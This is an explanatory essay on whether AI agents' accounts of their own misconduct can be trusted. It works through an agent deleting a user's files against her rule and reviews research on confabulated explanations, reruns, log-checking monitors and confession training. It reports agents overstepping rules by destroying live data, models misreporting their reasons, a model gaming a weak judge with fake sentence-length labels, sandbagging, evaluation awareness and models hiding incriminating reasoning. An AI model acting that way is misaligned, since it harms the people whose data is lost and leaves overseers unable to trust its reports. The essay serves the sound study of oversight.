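The principle is respectable, since many people think it worse to kill than to let someone die. It favoured going straight on in both versions. But GPT-5.2 followed it in only one, and all five predictors that had read the explanation were wrong about its choice in the other. The simplest rule that fits both choices is to spare the women, and the explanation didn't mention that rule.

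Two answers can't establish that GPT-5.2 was following that rule, because each model answered each question only once, and models sometimes answer the same question differently. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of its own answer to the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely cause.

The example supports the view that a confabulated justification gives no ground for trust, even though the justification's argument still holds. But a reason that didn't move the agent can still predict its behaviour if it usually occurs together with the real cause. Suppose the server sends a warning whenever the disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes old files whenever it reads a warning. If the agent says it deleted the files because the disk was nearly full, Joan will predict its behaviour correctly until the server sends a warning by mistake. On average, models' explanations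 did help Mayne's predictors.

### Two accounts of the same log

Joan's log might show her rule at the start, then a summary that left it out, then a disk figure of 96%, and then the deletion. A model could write either the excuse or the justification from this log, and each would cite real entries. Which one Joan gets might depend on how she words her question, as with Lemkin's question to the Replit agent, or on a line in the system prompt.

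One might conclude that confabulation removes the distinction between excuses and justifications. An agent's choice between them would then reflect what its training and prompt had made likely, and would be no evidence of why it deleted the folder.

This is largely right about what Joan can infer from the type of account, but it doesn't make the types the same. The excuse implies that the agent would have asked if it had still had the rule, whereas the justification implies that it would have gone ahead even with the rule. They therefore call for different fixes. If the excuse is true, Joan should make sure that the rule appears in every summary. If the justification is true, that wouldn't help, and she should either write an exception into the rule or take away the agent's power to delete files.

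The distinction also affects what other people may do. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, explains that early English law treated a hangman as justified and a person who killed by accident as only excused. The accidental killer escaped punishment for the killing but forfeited his goods. Since forfeiture was abolished in 1828, both defences have led to acquittal. But modern writers argue that other people may help with justified conduct and may not resist it, and that the reverse is true of conduct that is only excusable. If Joan or another agent sees the deletion under way and has to decide whether to stop it, the disk figures and the value of the logs are relevant, but the first agent's motive isn't.

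Lawyers disagree about where the line between excuse and justification falls, especially when someone acts on a mistake. Smith imagines Dan, who uses force against Peter because he wrongly thinks Peter is attacking a third person. Robinson would say Dan is at most excused. According to *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, this claim depends on the idea that others should assist only people who are justified, and a bystander who knew the facts should not help Dan. On a reasons theory, Dan might be justified if he had good grounds for his belief. *Justification and Excuse*, a reply to the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, reports that he goes further. He would replace the traditional tests with a general and "conceptually fuzzy" formula, and he considers an act justified if people would think it warranted.

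An agent that resets a live database on good evidence that it is a test copy is in Dan's position. In a borderline case like this, lawyers could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the agent's account is an excuse or a justification. Joan, however, doesn't know what led to the deletion, and a clearer definition wouldn't help her find out.

### Whether accounts ever had to be true

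Perhaps none of this matters to how accounts work in society. Mills (1940), in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*, held that the function of language is to coordinate people's actions, rather than to express something private that came before the words. If so, an excuse works when the questioner accepts it and everyone carries on, whether or not it names the real cause. This view of excuses may owe more to later sociologists than to Mills. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* argues that he was mainly interested in the vocabularies of motive themselves, not in talk, and that nobody has carried out the research he proposed.

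In a commentary published with Calhoun (2024), *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, the philosopher Heidi Maibom gives a different reason to think that people can cooperate without knowing one another's minds. Suppose two people play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each will cooperate only after predicting that the other will. Neither can make the prediction first, because each decision depends on the other. Social norms solve the problem because people can follow them without predicting what others will do. In a coffee bar in Florence, a customer pays the cashier, hands the receipt to the barista and gets her coffee, and nobody has to work out what anybody else believes or wants.

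Trust can also rest on such arrangements. When Maibom bought a print from a gallery and left it to be shipped, she relied less on the owner than on galleries' need for a good reputation and on a small claims court that could help her if the print never came. Similarly, Joan may keep using her agent after a worthless apology because she has good backups.

But Maibom also describes arriving by bus in a remote part of Colombia, where two men on motorcycles offered her and a friend a lift to their hotel. It was getting late and she didn't know what protection she would have, so she thought hard about whether to trust them. Trusting an agent that can delete a company's live data and its backups, as PocketOS's agent could, is more like trusting the men on the motorcycles than trusting the barista.

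In Mills's own view, accounts also do more than smooth over conflict. He wrote that other people take what someone says as a sign of what that person will do next. An account can be such a sign without being true about the past, but only if it has some connection with future conduct. Once listeners learn that it has none, they should stop using it to predict what the speaker will do.

Keeping the peace is not always good, either. Babic and colleagues note that justifications might merely placate people and suppress criticism, and they reject this as a reason for giving them. If an agent's apologies kept Joan calm while it went on deleting her files, they would keep the peace, as this view requires, but she would be worse off.

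### Reasons as commitments

People confabulate too, and their accounts still help them live together. One explanation is that a person who gives a reason commits herself to acting on it later. McGeer (2015) develops this idea in *Mind-making practices* as part of a "regulative view" of how people understand one another. She argues that people mainly shape their own minds, and one another's, to fit shared norms. The usual view is that they explain and predict behaviour by detecting the mental states that cause it.

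McGeer compares this to chess. A player who sees her opponent make a senseless move assumes that one of them has made a mistake and needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what private rules he is following. In the same way, when someone's conduct seems wrong or strange, people demand an explanation or an excuse, and if it is inadequate they demand that the person conform in future. Even good players still depend on each other for correction.

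This also explains why people usually take a speaker's word about her own mind. On McGeer's account, she has "maker's knowledge" of her intentions, meaning that she can make what she says about them true, though she doesn't observe them especially accurately.

de Bruin and Strijbos (2019), in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, apply the idea to Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the identical stockings. They imagine a participant named Josephine, who says that she chose the pair on the right for its knitting pattern, when in fact its position decided her choice. From then on, she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to her friends. Her explanation of the first choice was false and remains false. But when she later says that she likes the pattern, people can take her word for it, because she has brought her behaviour into line with what she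 said.

Josephine could also correct the explanation. If the experimenters told her about the effect of position and she took part again, she might cite position as the cause. De Bruin and Strijbos think ordinary people would do this, but they haven't tested it, and the evidence is mixed. In one choice-blindness experiment, 85% of the people who had missed every swap believed they would notice a swap if someone tried it on them. Some doubted the researchers even after hearing about the swaps.

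Some patients with severe memory disorders confabulate without apparent concern, and don't use memory aids or ask other people to correct them. De Bruin and Strijbos argue that other people stop treating such patients as authorities on themselves because they can't make their words and conduct consistent again.

Excuses and justifications create different commitments. If Ana blames the traffic, she accepts that six o'clock was the deadline, and Ruth can expect her to allow for traffic next time. If Ana says she was driving a sick man to hospital, she commits to being late only for something about as serious. She also loses the right to complain if Ruth returns something of hers late for an equally good reason. Both commitments can guide Ana's later behaviour even if she was wrong about what delayed her. A confabulated excuse would guide her less well, because it might lead her to allow for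 traffic when parties were the problem.

### Agents that keep no record of what they said

An account works as a commitment only if the speaker retains it and it affects what she does. An agent can retain an account within one session. If it writes that it will ask before deleting anything else, that sentence is in its context when the next deletion comes up, and may make it more likely to ask. But if the next session starts with an empty context, the commitment is lost. In this respect the agent resembles the patients de Bruin and Strijbos describe, although the cause is different.

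The regulative view offers another reading of GPT-5.2's two answers. A person who had just rejected active measures would probably notice if the next question tempted her to take them. She could then keep to the principle or admit that she didn't really hold it. GPT-5.2 answered the two versions separately, so it had no earlier statement to be consistent with. An experimenter could put both versions in one conversation and vary whether GPT-5.2's first explanation stays in the context. If GPT-5.2 went straight on both times, and did so less often without the explanation, the stated principle would have begun to influence its choices. The first explanation might still have been false, as Josephine's was.

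Joan could save the agent's promise in a file that the harness adds to every new session. But the promise would then be one more standing instruction, and the agent has already broken one. PocketOS's rule against destructive actions did not prevent the deletion. Joan's file also wouldn't reach copies of the same model that work for other people, and the developer might replace the model next month with one that never made the promise.

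Joan can't rely on talking the matter through either. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. A conversation with an AI agent, they write, is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. An agent can correctly explain why Joan's rule matters and still break it in the next session.

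The usual reason for accepting imperfect accounts from people applies only partly to agents. What an agent says can influence what it does within a session, and saved notes can extend that influence. But someone else has to keep any commitment that must last longer.

### Who has to answer

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who deploys an agent, whom they call the principal, has "strict moral answerability" for what it does. She owes an answer to the people affected even if she was not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions.

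One example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each message without losing the benefit of having an agent. Instead, she sets out in advance the rules and values it should follow and the cases it should refer to her, then reviews what it did and revises these instructions. If the agent told a journalist about a colleague's unpublished results, she would have to answer to the colleague even if the agent had apologized.

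The head of the group could answer without accepting blame, by offering her own excuse or justification for giving the agent access to confidential messages. She might confabulate too, but she will probably remember what she told her colleague, she can change the agent's permissions to fit it, and the colleague can hold her to it. Her account can therefore work in the way McGeer describes.

The principal can't answer for everything, however, because some causes are outside her control. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying what the agent should do, in translating that for the agent, in the agent's compliance, and in inspection afterwards, each of which they think points to a different responsible party. Joan should answer if her rule was unclear or if she never read the logs. If the rule was clear but the harness left it out of a summary, the harness's maker has more to explain.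 If the agent had the rule in its context and deleted the folder anyway, only the model's developer can retrain it.

After Lemkin lost his database, the agent said it had panicked, but that explanation didn't commit anyone to doing anything. Replit could separate test databases from live ones, and it did. A company can make a promise about its product and keep it across many sessions and model versions.

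Strict answerability seems too demanding when a principal had almost no chance to take precautions. William Baude asked an agent to correct some page numbers and could hardly have foreseen that he would lose his lecture notes. The files were also his own, so he owed nobody else an answer. Here the developer owes most of the explanation, because it knew far more about what the agent might do.

### What the listener may still rely on

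Confabulation undermines an excuse more than a justification. Without its claim about the cause, a confabulated excuse is little more than an admission that the act was wrong. A confabulated justification can still contain a sound argument, which Joan may use to judge the deletion and improve her rule. But it may also do more harm than a confabulated excuse if she mistakes the argument for a description of the agent, because she might then give the agent more freedom based on a principle it doesn't follow.

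In the table, an account is true if it gives the actual reason for the act, and confabulated if it gives a different reason or is right only by luck. The table applies to cases where the act needed an account, the circumstances were as the agent described them, and nobody else has agreed to keep the agent's commitments.

| Account | What the listener may still rely on | What the listener should not rely on |
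|---|---|---|
| True excuse | The named cause, as something to repair | An improvement if nobody repairs it |
| Confabulated excuse | The admission that the act was wrong, where the rule confirms it | The named cause, or any repair aimed at it |
| True justification | The argument, if it is sound, and the reason as a guide to when the agent would do the same again | Obedience to the rule when that reason applies |
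| Confabulated justification | The argument, if it is sound, for judging this act and revising the rule | The reason as a guide to what the agent will do next |

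## How to check an account before relying on it

Suppose Joan's agent breaks her rule again by deleting the folder of product photographs that her live shop uses, and says it thought the folder was a copy. Before she decides what to change, she can compare this account with the log, rerun the task without the claimed cause, ask whether the reason would have permitted the deletion, and watch what the agent does afterwards. Checking the log takes minutes and watching the agent can take months, so it makes sense to do the checks in that order.

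### Comparing the account with the log

Joan can't prove from the log why the agent deleted the folder, but she may find evidence against the stated reason. She should check what the agent had read before it ran the command. If, ten steps earlier, it had opened a settings file that named this folder as the one the shop uses, the excuse looks weak. If the folders were called "photos" and "photos-2" and nothing in the session showed which one the shop used, the excuse remains plausible.

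Commands and their outputs are safer evidence than the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contained.

A long session can contain thousands of steps, and researchers have built tools to search the logs. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the log against them. It found violations that a check of the final result would have missed. The tool in *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent could not recover, and identifies the part of the log that contradicts the agent's claim. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) notes that such tools mostly serve developers, and proposes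 using the same logs to build explanations for ordinary users.

These tools use language models as judges, and a model that has to explain an action may just defend it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached three language models as explainers to an agent that adjusts power generation to German demand. Each explainer was given 20 cases in which the agent took an objectively wrong action, and rationalised the action in 80% to 95% of them. Joan should therefore give a second model a specific claim to check, rather than ask it why the agent acted.

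Even then, the second model may be too suspicious. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026), models judged a scorekeeper who reported what each choice in a game had paid. After the fourth round, the payouts might have changed or the scorekeeper might have started lying. The models also saw the verified result of one round beside the scorekeeper's report, which was enough to tell whether the scorekeeper was lying. A 72-billion-parameter model caught every liar, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

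The models in this game had to answer with one letter and no reasoning, and most of the models in both studies date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But Joan should allow for such errors when she uses a checker. Suppose 60 of every 100 accounts are true, and her checker flags all 40 false ones and 38% of the true ones. It then flags 63 accounts, 23 of which are true, and passes 37, all of which are true. She can therefore rely on an account that passes, but should read the log herself when one is flagged.

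### Rerunning the task without the claimed cause

The agent's excuse implies that it would not have deleted the folder if it had known the folder was live. To test this, Joan needs a saved copy of the session from just before the deletion and a copy of the server where deletions do no harm. She starts the agent from that point 40 times, and it deletes the folder in 30 of those runs. The runs differ because the program picks each token partly at random. She then clearly labels the folder as live and runs the task 40 more times.

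The excuse gains support if the agent now deletes the folder in 2 of 40 runs, but not if it deletes it in 28, because the agent is then behaving much the same when the folder's status is obvious. Chance could easily produce a difference of two deletions. It could also hide a small real effect, since 40 runs of each kind are too few to reliably show that a label prevents one deletion in ten.

To check whether something in an agent's history caused its failure, Joan has to rerun the agent with only the supposed cause changed. This is the "executed counterfactual" in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). Asking a model to imagine what the agent would have done is not enough, because the model may rely on the same common beliefs that make a confabulation plausible.

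The label might work for the wrong reason. "LIVE: DO NOT DELETE" corrects a mistake about the folder, but it also contains an order, which might stop an agent that already knew the folder was live. "Photographs used by the shop" would be a better label because it only describes the folder. Joan could also try an equally prominent label with irrelevant information, such as the photographer's name. If the agent still deletes the folder in about 30 of 40 runs, she can rule out the mere presence of a label as the explanation.

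Joan can also run the test in reverse: she could take a task in which the agent leaves a live folder alone, make the folder look like a copy, and see whether the agent deletes it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations in both directions for reward models, which score other models' responses during training. It adds the supposed cause to a low-scoring response and removes it from a high-scoring one. The explanation has stronger support if the first score rises and the second falls.

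This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a rerun as it does at work. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, as one of the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. If Joan's agent recognised the duplicate server as a test, it might leave the folder intact in every run, with or without a label, and she would not learn whether its excuse was true.

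### What reruns can't show about the original deletion

Rerunning the agent shows how often it deletes the folder in this kind of situation, but can't establish why it did so the time Joan lost her photographs.

Suppose the 40 runs give the exact rates. The agent deletes the unlabelled folder in 30 runs and the labelled one in 2. At most 2 of those 30 deletions would have happened even with the label, so at least 28 of them, or 93%, depended on the missing label. The original deletion probably did too, but it may have been one that would have happened anyway.

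The other result is just as inconclusive about whether the missing label caused the original deletion. If the agent deletes the labelled folder in 28 of 40 runs, it spares the folder in 12, so the missing label could account for anywhere from 2 to 12 of the 30 deletions of the unlabelled folder. Joan has no good reason to believe the excuse, but there is up to a 40% chance that a label would have saved her photographs that night.

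She needs to know the agent's disposition to decide what it may do tomorrow, as long as the developer hasn't replaced the model since. The single event matters more if she wants to blame someone for it or make a claim against a vendor.

### The same test on a justification

The agent could have justified deleting Joan's old logs by saying that the disk was nearly full. She can test that claim by rerunning the task with most of the disk empty.

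| Account | What Joan changes | Deletions before the change | Deletions if the account is right | Deletions if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took the photographs for a copy | She marks the folder as live | 30 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| It deleted the logs because the disk was nearly full | She empties most of the disk | 30 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

If deletions of the logs fall from 28 to 2, the full disk did influence the agent's decision. This should reassure Joan less than the same result for the excuse. She can label a folder once, but disks keep filling up, and she now knows that the agent will put disk space ahead of her rule. If deletions stay at 28, the agent would probably have deleted the logs anyway, though the full disk may still be a good reason for deleting them.

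She can also test how far the agent's principle extends by keeping the disk full but replacing the old logs with unpaid invoices. An agent that was weighing disk space against the value of the files should now stop and ask. If it deletes the invoices as readily as the logs, its justification covered the need for disk space but not the value of the files, which it also needed to weigh.

### Asking whoever owns the rule

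Joan cannot learn from reruns whether a reason was good enough. She has to judge that herself, because the rule is hers. It requires the agent to ask before deleting anything, including copies. So even if the agent sincerely believed the folder was a copy, it still broke the rule by not asking, and its mistake excuses only the loss of the photographs.

In a larger firm, the owner of the rule may not be the person using the agent. For example, a lawyer may have written the rule about customer records for reasons the sales team doesn't know. It helps to ask the owner a general question, such as whether an agent may delete logs more than a year old when the disk is 95% full, because someone who knows how the incident ended may judge the reason by the result.

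The agent is a poor substitute for the rule's owner because it can recite a rule and still misapply it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents playing poker estimated their chances, restated the rule for using them, and then made a decision. In 13.9% of decisions, they misapplied the rule they had just stated. One agent wrote that it should raise if its chance of winning exceeded a threshold, which came to about 0.22. It estimated its chance at 0.42 but did not raise because the hand was only of "marginal strength". Telling the agents to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors to 6.8%.

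### Watching what the agent does next

Joan can check both accounts against what the agent does next. If the excuse was true, wrongful deletions should stop once her folders have clear names. If the justification was true, the agent should leave files alone while the disk has space and start deleting again when it fills.

A rare fault takes a long time to reappear. If the agent wrongly deletes something in 1 of every 50 tasks, it has a 67% chance of completing the next 20 without a deletion even if the fault is still there. Joan would need about 150 clean tasks in a row before the chance of such a streak fell to 5%. Reruns are much faster because they recreate the situation in which the agent went wrong. If the agent deletes the folder in three out of four reruns, on average, it has less than a 2% chance of leaving the folder alone in three consecutive reruns.

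### Rewarding an explanation for naming the cause

Few owners will run 80 trials after every mishap, so it would be better if agents gave accurate accounts in the first place. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) in effect built the rerun test into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

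In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses "helpful". The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stays late". If the model switches to "take credit", the word changed its decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model earns a reward if and only if its explanation follows this rule.

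Phi-CCT is the correlation between whether inserted words changed a model's answers and whether its explanations mentioned them. A model scores 0 if it mentions every inserted word or none of them, and 1 if it mentions all the words that changed its answers and no others. Suppose 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50. Its score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ (50 × 50), or 0.6.

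Training raised the score for random words to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B, both small open models. At these scores, if both kinds of mistake were equally common, the models would be right about whether to mention a word 77% and 70% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had made no difference. So a model may be able to detect an influence and still leave it out of its account.

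The method is not yet ready to explain why an agent deleted a folder. The researchers determined which words mattered before training began, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers changing to fit those labels. Skill with random words also carried over only weakly to hints about what the user or someone else believed. Llama scored 0.178 on those hints, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. An agent's session also contains thousands of possible causes, and each would need its own rerun.

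### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is prompted to write a separate report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubtful judgements. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing any reward the cheating earned.

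In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a percentage of all responses, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also tried training with a weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the true length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted these labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest admission is easy to write and easy to verify. Even if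 a lie would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more often than that.

This argument depends on the fault being easy to describe. Suppose a judge would notice a hidden fault 1 time in 100, but would misunderstand an honest description of the fault and mark it down 10 times in 100. The model would then score higher by leaving the fault out and confessing to something trivial.

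Confessions also describe a model's actions better than its motives. Barak and colleagues found that after further training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to state plainly which instruction they had failed to follow. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The models had read that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit.

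In a separate comparison, many of the tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. On these tests, a monitor that read the model's confessions often did worse than one that read its reasoning. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and still omit a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

Further training may also make an agent less likely to admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times by the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the 20 runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted failure on between 26% and 90% of those it failed. Penalising departures from the original model's behaviour on failed puzzles made the admissions more consistent, though the smallest models then solved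 fewer puzzles. If larger agents behave similarly, Joan can't assume that a new version will admit failure as reliably as the one she trusts, even if it does the work equally well.

A related risk is that training a model to confess will change how it works. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reduces this risk by putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

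### What listeners' approval would teach an agent

Users seldom know why an agent acted as it did. Asking them to rate its accounts would be an easier way to improve those accounts, but they would be rating how acceptable each one sounds. Cheah and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that rewarded explanations for convincing a judge model. They think it favours plausible explanations over true ones.

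Kox's scouts thought better of a partner that blamed an error than of one that admitted a choice. This suggests that an agent trained to get good ratings from people like them would learn to describe its choices as errors. It might also learn to take the blame when its competence was in question, even if a faulty tool was responsible, because people seem to like that. The agent would not need to intend to deceive anyone, because training would make well-received accounts more likely whatever had caused the failure.

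Approval is still useful for judging whether an account is clear, polite or short enough to read. But using it to decide which cause the account should name is dangerous. Training for that purpose needs a score based on something other than the listener's reaction, such as the result of a rerun.

### A robot that plans with the rules it cites

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, avoid the problem by building a system whose explanations come from the same rules as its actions. They call explanations that cite norms the system doesn't follow "crass and manipulative".

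In the running example, a robot with enough money for only one item goes to a shop that sells a watch and a pair of glasses. It has a rule to leave with as many items as possible, and a more important rule not to leave with anything it hasn't bought. The robot will never break the more important rule to satisfy the lesser one, however many items it could gain. Rules of equal importance have weights, so the robot can trade violations of one against violations of another. It searches for the plan that breaks its rules least, then buys the glasses and leaves.

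When someone asks the robot why it didn't leave with everything, it works out the best plan for doing so, which involves walking out with glasses it hasn't paid for. It compares that plan with the one it chose, using its own priorities, and replies that the alternative "would have broken more important rules". This is a justification, and it is accurate because the robot chose its plan by the same kind of comparison. The user can also ask what the robot would have done without one of its rules, and it plans again to answer. Joan has to rerun her agent dozens of times to get that information.

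The design's benefits come with major limitations. The robot needs an exact model of how its world works and must be able to observe all of it, and its actions must always have the expected result. Someone has to write each rule in a formal logic, and users have to phrase their questions in set ways. The robot's answers also don't take into account what the listener already knows.

These assumptions also leave the robot with almost no excuses. It can report that something was impossible, as when someone asks why it didn't buy both items. But because it has complete knowledge, it never mistakes a live folder for a copy and has to explain the error. Joan uses a language model because her folders are badly named and her instructions are incomplete.

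She could combine the two by letting the language model do the work while a small program with written rules approves or refuses each deletion. The program could accurately report why it allowed a deletion, but she would be no more certain why the model requested it.

### Whether a checked account repairs more trust

None of the trust-repair experiments with accountants, robots or scouts directly tested the effect of checking an account, because none gave people the same account with and without a check. Kim's second experiment came closest. In it, a candidate who denied fraud seemed more honest after a board cleared her than a similar candidate did in the first experiment, where nobody ruled on the charge. But being cleared would probably have helped her even if she had said nothing.

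A direct test could give four groups of owners the same excuse about a copied folder. The first group would get only the excuse, and the second would also get the relevant part of the log. The third and fourth would get the excuse and the results of a rerun, with deletions falling from 30 to 2 for the third group and from 30 to 28 for the fourth. A useful check should raise trust in the third group and lower it in the fourth. If trust rose in both, people would be responding to the appearance of a test rather than to its result.

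### When a remedy does more than an account

Joan may not need to know the cause. Suppose replacing the photographs would cost $20,000, and she puts the chance of another deletion this year at 10%. Her expected loss is $2,000. An excuse that persuades her to halve that estimate brings the expected loss down to $1,000, but only if the excuse is true. A nightly backup that she has tested, and that the agent can't reach, might reduce the cost of a deletion to $500. Her expected loss would then be $50, even if the agent were just as likely to delete the folder again.

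Restoring the data therefore helps more than any account when the loss is reversible. Narrowing the agent's permissions helps more when a repeat would be disastrous or the checks have left the cause unclear. If the agent can move files to a holding folder but can't erase them, it no longer matters much whether it misread a name or ignored a rule. However, Joan then has to empty the folder herself.

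A narrower safeguard is to make the agent check its assumptions before it acts. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, a language model lists the assumptions behind an instruction and the evidence that would confirm them, and the robot then checks its sensors, access records or policies. The researchers tried this on only ten everyday cases. Joan's agent would have listed the assumption that the folder was a copy, and checking the shop's settings would have shown that it wasn't.

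Compensation matters most when the loss is permanent, such as orders that customers placed elsewhere while the shop was down. Even an accurate explanation doesn't bring those orders back. Having to pay for them also gives the vendor a reason to prevent another outage, regardless of how its agent explains what happened.

Some agents, however, have to take actions that nobody can undo. If Joan's agent answers customers' emails, it has to be able to send messages, and she can't take one back once a customer has read it. If it promises someone a refund she doesn't owe, she will have to find out why, and she should start with the log.
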